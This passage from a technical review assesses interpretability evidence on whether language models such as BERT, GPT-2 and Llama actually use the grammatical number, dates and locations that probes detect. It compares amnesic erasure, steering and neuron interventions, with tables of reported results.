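A probe could find where phrases begin and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions of words it could see. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use the information at that stage, and suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result is less clear for hidden words, which BERT was trained to predict. Erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy on these from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%, slightly more than erasing random directions did. Probe accuracy for a property had almost no correlation with how much erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy, though the six properties tested are too few for a firm conclusion.

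The larger effects have a different problem. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so erasing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whatever those directions are. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with two gentler methods. Mean projection erases one direction per class, from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. These are the percentages of words that BERT still got right, with the result of erasing as many random directions in brackets:

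| Method | Type of link | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, erasing random directions lowered accuracy more than erasing the property did in two of the three cases. With the gentler methods, erasing random directions barely lowered accuracy, while erasing the property still lowered it by 4 to 29 percentage points. So BERT does use parts of speech and grammatical links, but far less than the original figures suggest. Most of the drop was on function words such as determiners and conjunctions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the true labels as an extra input and retrained the final step, accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that the gentler methods had removed little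 else.

Erasing a property can also fail to reveal that the model uses it, because the model may have another copy. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives an example with the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In six models, reversing a small set of directions at the last token made the model choose the wrong name. Erasing the same directions left the answer mostly intact, probably because later layers could get the information again from earlier tokens. Barez and colleagues distinguish erasing, which tests whether a model needs the information, from swapping in an activation from another run, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior.

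### Pushing an activation and setting a neuron

Instead of erasing a reading, researchers can change it. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Often v is the difference between two class means. If adding a v that points from singular to plural makes the model write plural verbs, the model responds to something along v. That may not be grammatical number, because v also contains any other difference between the two sets of examples. A large α can also produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, and the output may change simply because the model stops working normally.

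The usual check is to push the activations equally far in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* does this in activations with 2,048 entries, where a random direction is almost at right angles to the one under study and also to most other directions that the model uses. A random push may therefore be too easy a comparison.

Steering a model along the same direction can have different effects in different prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes steering a model along a direction that separates factual statements from non-factual ones. On questions about chakras, the steering had opposite effects in an empty prompt and after a long conversation.

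Setting the value of a single neuron is the narrowest of these interventions. A neuron, which is one unit of a feed-forward block, computes roughly a weighted sum of the activation, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Researchers can fix the neuron's value at zero or another number while the model runs, which steers the model along that output vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the effect may come from something other than the property under study. Other neurons may also compensate for the change.

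### Subject number and the verb

Researchers have tested grammatical number more than any other property. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the early work. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences in which an older type of network chose the wrong verb form. They adjusted its activations so that a probe's reading moved slightly closer to the correct number, and the network became more accurate. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues changed whether BERT's activations marked words as inside or outside a relative clause, and its verb forms changed as English grammar predicts. This suggests that BERT uses part of the sentence's structure as well as number. But these effects were modest, at most 35 percentage points in the second study.

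Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got much larger effects. They used INLP to find up to eight directions that separate singular subjects from plural ones, and then changed BERT's activations by

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

where each b is one of the directions and each λ is the activation's reading along it. If a reading is 3, α = 1 sets it to 0, α = 2 turns it into −3, and α = 5 turns it into −12. The largest effects came with α = 5, which puts the activation on the opposite side at four times the original distance.

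The test sentences had a clause between the subject and a hidden verb, which could be "is" or "are". BERT ranked the correct form higher in 91.7% of them, but in only 15.4% after Hao and Linzen changed the activations at every position in layer 8. It behaved as if the subject had the opposite grammatical number. General damage can't easily explain this, because a broken model choosing between two verbs would be right about half the time.

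Where BERT stores the subject's grammatical number depends on the layer and the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" shows that the subject is singular. Changing the activation at "author" alone, in any of layers 0 to 6, brought accuracy on such sentences close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the number. Changing the activation at "author", either alone or together with the one at "admires", had no effect on accuracy for these sentences. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the number over several positions when the sentence has more than one cue to it.

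Another reason may be that BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and verbs, as Lasri and colleagues found in a study Millière describes. Hao and Linzen fitted their directions to subjects, so the change may not have affected how BERT encoded the number of the verb "admires".

By layer 8, changing the activation only at the subject lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while changing it at every position lowered accuracy to 15.4%. In layers 10 to 12, changing activations along the subject's directions had no effect. But when Hao and Linzen fitted new directions at the hidden verb and changed the activation there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. Information about grammatical number starts at the subject and ends up at the position where BERT has to choose the verb.

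They repeated the main test on 25 other copies of BERT, trained from different random starting weights, and got similar results. They also applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted these words as well as before. The same change along eight random directions made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 53 times as high. The number directions probably do less damage because a word like "happy" has a reading close to zero along them, so the change reverses little, while its readings along random directions are larger. However, their sentences all followed one template, and ordinary text may give BERT other cues.

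### One agreement direction in newer models

Schiffman looked for something similar in three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The search combined the activations with the slopes of the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", so it favoured directions that affect the verb and along which activations vary a lot. In late layers of every model, one direction scored far higher than the rest.

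Schiffman scored each change by AUC, here the share of pairs in which a plural prompt leads to a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does. Keeping only the variation along this direction gave an AUC of at least 0.91 in every model, and reversing the direction gave at most 0.10. With "The key next to the cabinets", reversing it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

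Removing the direction gave an AUC of at most 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected if no information about number remained. The rest of the activation therefore still varies with the subject's number, or with something related to it, and pushes the verb toward the wrong form. This variation may reflect the other noun in the prompt.

Adjusting the direction at each step as the models wrote freely caused agreement errors in all six. GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal", and Llama 3.1 mixed up "has" and "have", which were not among the four verbs used to find the direction, so the direction does more than raise those verbs' scores. Readings along it also correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons involving the other models.

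Schiffman chose the direction for its effect on verbs, so the effect itself is unsurprising. The more informative findings are that a single direction was enough and that it was largely the same as a direction from contrastive steering, which compares the activations of contrasting prompts. One standard way to fit a probe, taking the difference between class means, does much the same. A simple probe for number therefore probably reads something close to what the model uses in these layers. Boguraev and colleagues found directions for verb forms in 15 languages that also changed the models' output, so such effects aren't limited to English.

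### When the probe judges the result

Li and Subramani, whose probes decoded inflection almost perfectly, also tried to steer it. They took the mean activation of one class, such as "-ing" forms, subtracted the mean of another, such as past tenses, and added a multiple of the difference to the activation of a word like "jumped". They judged whether this had worked by their linear probe's prediction, not by the model's output. In most models, adding five times the difference usually changed the prediction to the new class. They conclude that inflection is "highly steerable".

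For a linear probe, this result is close to a matter of arithmetic. If w is the probe's weight vector, then

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

so the push changes every word's reading by the same amount. Suppose past tenses average −1 on some scale, "-ing" forms average 1, and the probe's cut-off is 0. Adding the difference once raises each reading by 2, and adding it five times raises each by 10, which takes nearly any past tense over the line. The same would happen if the model never used the direction for anything.

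The one exception was DeBERTa V3 Large, where steering suddenly became much less effective about three-quarters of the way through the model. This drop reflects how the probe's weights relate to the class means at that depth, but without the model's output, we can't tell whether DeBERTa uses inflection differently there.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) examines verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur in one sentence structure rather than another, such as "gave her a book" rather than "gave a book to her". Editing the strength of this bias in vectors extracted from language models shifted the models' preferences between structures accordingly. The vectors also encoded how far a sentence had departed from the verb's usual pattern, but the models did not use that information when producing text. Both properties could be read from the vectors, so only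 tests on the models' output could show which one the models used.

### Neurons for places and dates

To find out whether Llama 2 uses location and time, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. The activations of some of these neurons predicted location or time fairly well. In Llama 2 7B, the activation of one neuron in layer 19 had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model learned and uses these features, because the neurons were trained only through next-token prediction. But a neuron's activation can correlate with release date because the neuron responds to something else that changed over the decades, such as the style of titles.

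They tested this neuron with prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They set the neuron to a range of values and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade in all three prompts, which were about a famous song, a film and a book. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer.

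It is impressive that changing one neuron can shift the dates the model predicts, but three prompts are too few to show how often this works or whether the shift is consistent in size. The nine comparison neurons were the first nine in the layer and probably had nothing to do with numbers. A neuron that favours certain digits after "19", whatever the topic, would be a stricter comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark could also have held the time neuron at a set value in prompts about house numbers or prices, to check whether it affects numbers that aren't dates.

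They then set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten places in the text where the loss on the next token rose most:

| Neuron | What the ten contexts were about |
|---|---|
| Space, layer 20 (first) | Seven tropical climate codes after the word "Köppen", three temperatures or seasons |
| Space, layer 20 (second) | Five times the word "Europe", "Western" and "Southern" once each, and three others |
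| Time, layer 18 | Nine titles of songs or albums, mostly from the early 1990s, and one name |
| Time, layer 19 | Two digits of a year, otherwise mostly titles and names |

The losses rose by about 1.8 to 2.1 for the first space neuron. If the losses use natural logarithms, a rise of 2 divides the probability of the correct token by about seven. That is a large effect for a single neuron, and climate depends on latitude.

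These lists are weaker evidence for a location neuron than they first seem. A neuron that only marks the tropics would also correlate with latitude and produce the same list of climate codes. The second neuron could simply mark Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same worry about their own probes, which might detect features for regions instead of coordinates. The time neurons are even harder to interpret, because zeroing them mostly hurt the prediction of titles. They may encode the year, which could help the model predict which album came out then, or they may respond to pop music of a certain period.

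A top-ten list also omits the effect of zeroing a neuron in all other contexts. Every neuron has ten contexts where zeroing it raises the loss most, and those ten often share a theme. Measuring how much zeroing raises the average loss on geographical text and on other text, for these four neurons and for ordinary ones, would show whether the four are special.

### Moving a date or a city

For dates, Modell's steering experiment provides better evidence. It moved Llama 2 7B's answers about release dates towards a target year. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the steering hardly affected the model's ability to complete the sentence sensibly, so general damage to the model does not explain the shift. How well the steering worked, and in which layer it worked best, varied a lot with the target year. A single direction that represented "later" everywhere would not easily produce that variation.

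*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) identified directions in a model's activations that predict its answers to numerical questions, such as the year a person was born. Moving the activations along these directions made the answers rise or fall steadily. But it also had large effects on other numerical answers, so some of the directions may represent numerical size in general.

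*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested years that appear in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. At the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, a single direction controlled whether the model treated the year as past or future. No such direction turned up in an untrained model, and random directions did not have this effect. But in the early layers, swapping values along this direction also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that were not dates, so in those layers, at least, the effect seems to depend on how the number looks.

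The most direct attempt to test whether a model uses the locations a probe reads is *More than Correlation* (2023). Chen, Gan and colleagues changed the activations of city names in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in small steps that moved the probe's predicted position towards or away from the city's true position. The model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in. Its accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true position, and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it.

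Chen and colleagues say the difference arises because the model was already close to its best performance. But the two procedures change the activation by very different amounts. Suppose the probe is linear and each step changes its error by a tenth. Eighty steps towards the true position reduce the error almost to zero, with little movement after the first few dozen, while eighty steps away multiply it by about 2,000. An activation that far from normal could ruin the model's answer whatever the direction represents. The researchers compared their changes with random noise in another test, but not in this one.

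The other test used a separate classifier, trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When the researchers moved the activation for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although Japan still scored highest. This result is more convincing because the change was specific to the target and random noise had no such effect. But the classifier is itself a probe, and the residual stream carries forward anything added to it, so a shift at the last layer doesn't necessarily mean that the layers in between used the city's position.

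*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, also objects to scoring the answers against true geography, because GPT-Neo learned only to continue text and its success should depend on how well it continues text.

### Following a scene in the prompt

A model learns where Tokyo is in training and can recall it when the city's name appears. But if a prompt says that a cup stands left of a plate, the model has to compute where the cup is, because that information is only in the prompt.

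An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, studied the second kind. They used three tasks: inferring how two objects relate from a chain of statements about other objects, tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and finding a final position after a series of moves, rotations and other operations. The models had to pick an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. These are the English results for the instruction-trained versions of two models from 2024, with R² at the best layer:

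| Task | Qwen2.5 7B, answers right | Qwen2.5 7B, R² | Llama 3 8B, answers right | Llama 3 8B, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between objects | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Direction faced | 28% | −0.01 | 2% | −0.01 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

(An and colleagues' text also gives a value of about 0.25 for the final position in Qwen.) The probes recovered part of the layout but not the direction faced. R² peaked in the middle layers and then fell sharply, so the information was fading by the time the model had to answer. Llama's activations contained as much of the layout as Qwen's, but its answers were almost always wrong. It scored so far below chance that it probably failed to follow the answer format, so its results are a poor test of how a model uses spatial information.

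Results from interventions are mixed. In the task with moves and rotations, An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activations with ones from a different sequence of moves, and the answers shifted towards the other sequence's result. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18. Removing the most important spatial features, found with a sparse autoencoder, lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. They also report a 29% drop in accuracy on the direction faced. This can't be in percentage points, because no model got more than 28% of those answers right. If it is a relative drop, it takes a score near chance to somewhat below it, which is weak evidence that the model uses these features.

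They conclude that spatial information affects the answers, but that it fades quickly and is only weakly connected to the final decision. Only 12–18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks, so the models don't seem to build one map of a scene and use it for every task.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more success with simpler scenes. Pushing activations along directions for spatial relations changed the model's answer as intended in 74.3% of cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Opposite relations are the two ends of one axis, so they should work about equally well if the model used a three-dimensional layout to find positions. The push was applied at the final token, where the model predicts the next word, so some of these directions may only have made the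 word "above" or "left" more likely.

Neither study has much bearing on the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found, because a model could recall the coordinates of thousands of cities and still fail to keep track of three objects on a table.

### Why the case for grammar is stronger

Millière follows philosophical theories on which a representation must correlate with a property, the system must use that information to succeed at its task, and it must be able to get the property wrong. Grammatical number comes closest to meeting this standard. Reversing the encoded number in BERT or in much newer models makes them predict the wrong verb far more often than damaging them would. In BERT, the reversal doesn't affect unrelated predictions. The results also hold across many models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 32B.

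The evidence that models use what the probe reads is moderately good for dates. Steering changes the year the model gives, but researchers have tested it less widely, and some of the directions also affect other numbers. The evidence is weak for coordinates. None of these studies changed a city's location in the model to a chosen place and got the model to answer accordingly, and features for regions could explain both the neurons and the shifts in country scores.

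Part of the difference is that grammatical number is easier to test than location. Number has two values, and it is easy to spot when a verb switches between singular and plural. Location affects many answers, so a convincing test would have to check several of them. If researchers shifted Lyon's activation along the probe's directions by the equivalent of 300 km north, a model that uses coordinates should change its answers about distances, neighbouring cities and the length of a midsummer day, even if the country stayed the same. A model with only regional features would change its answers abruptly, when the shift crossed a border between regions.
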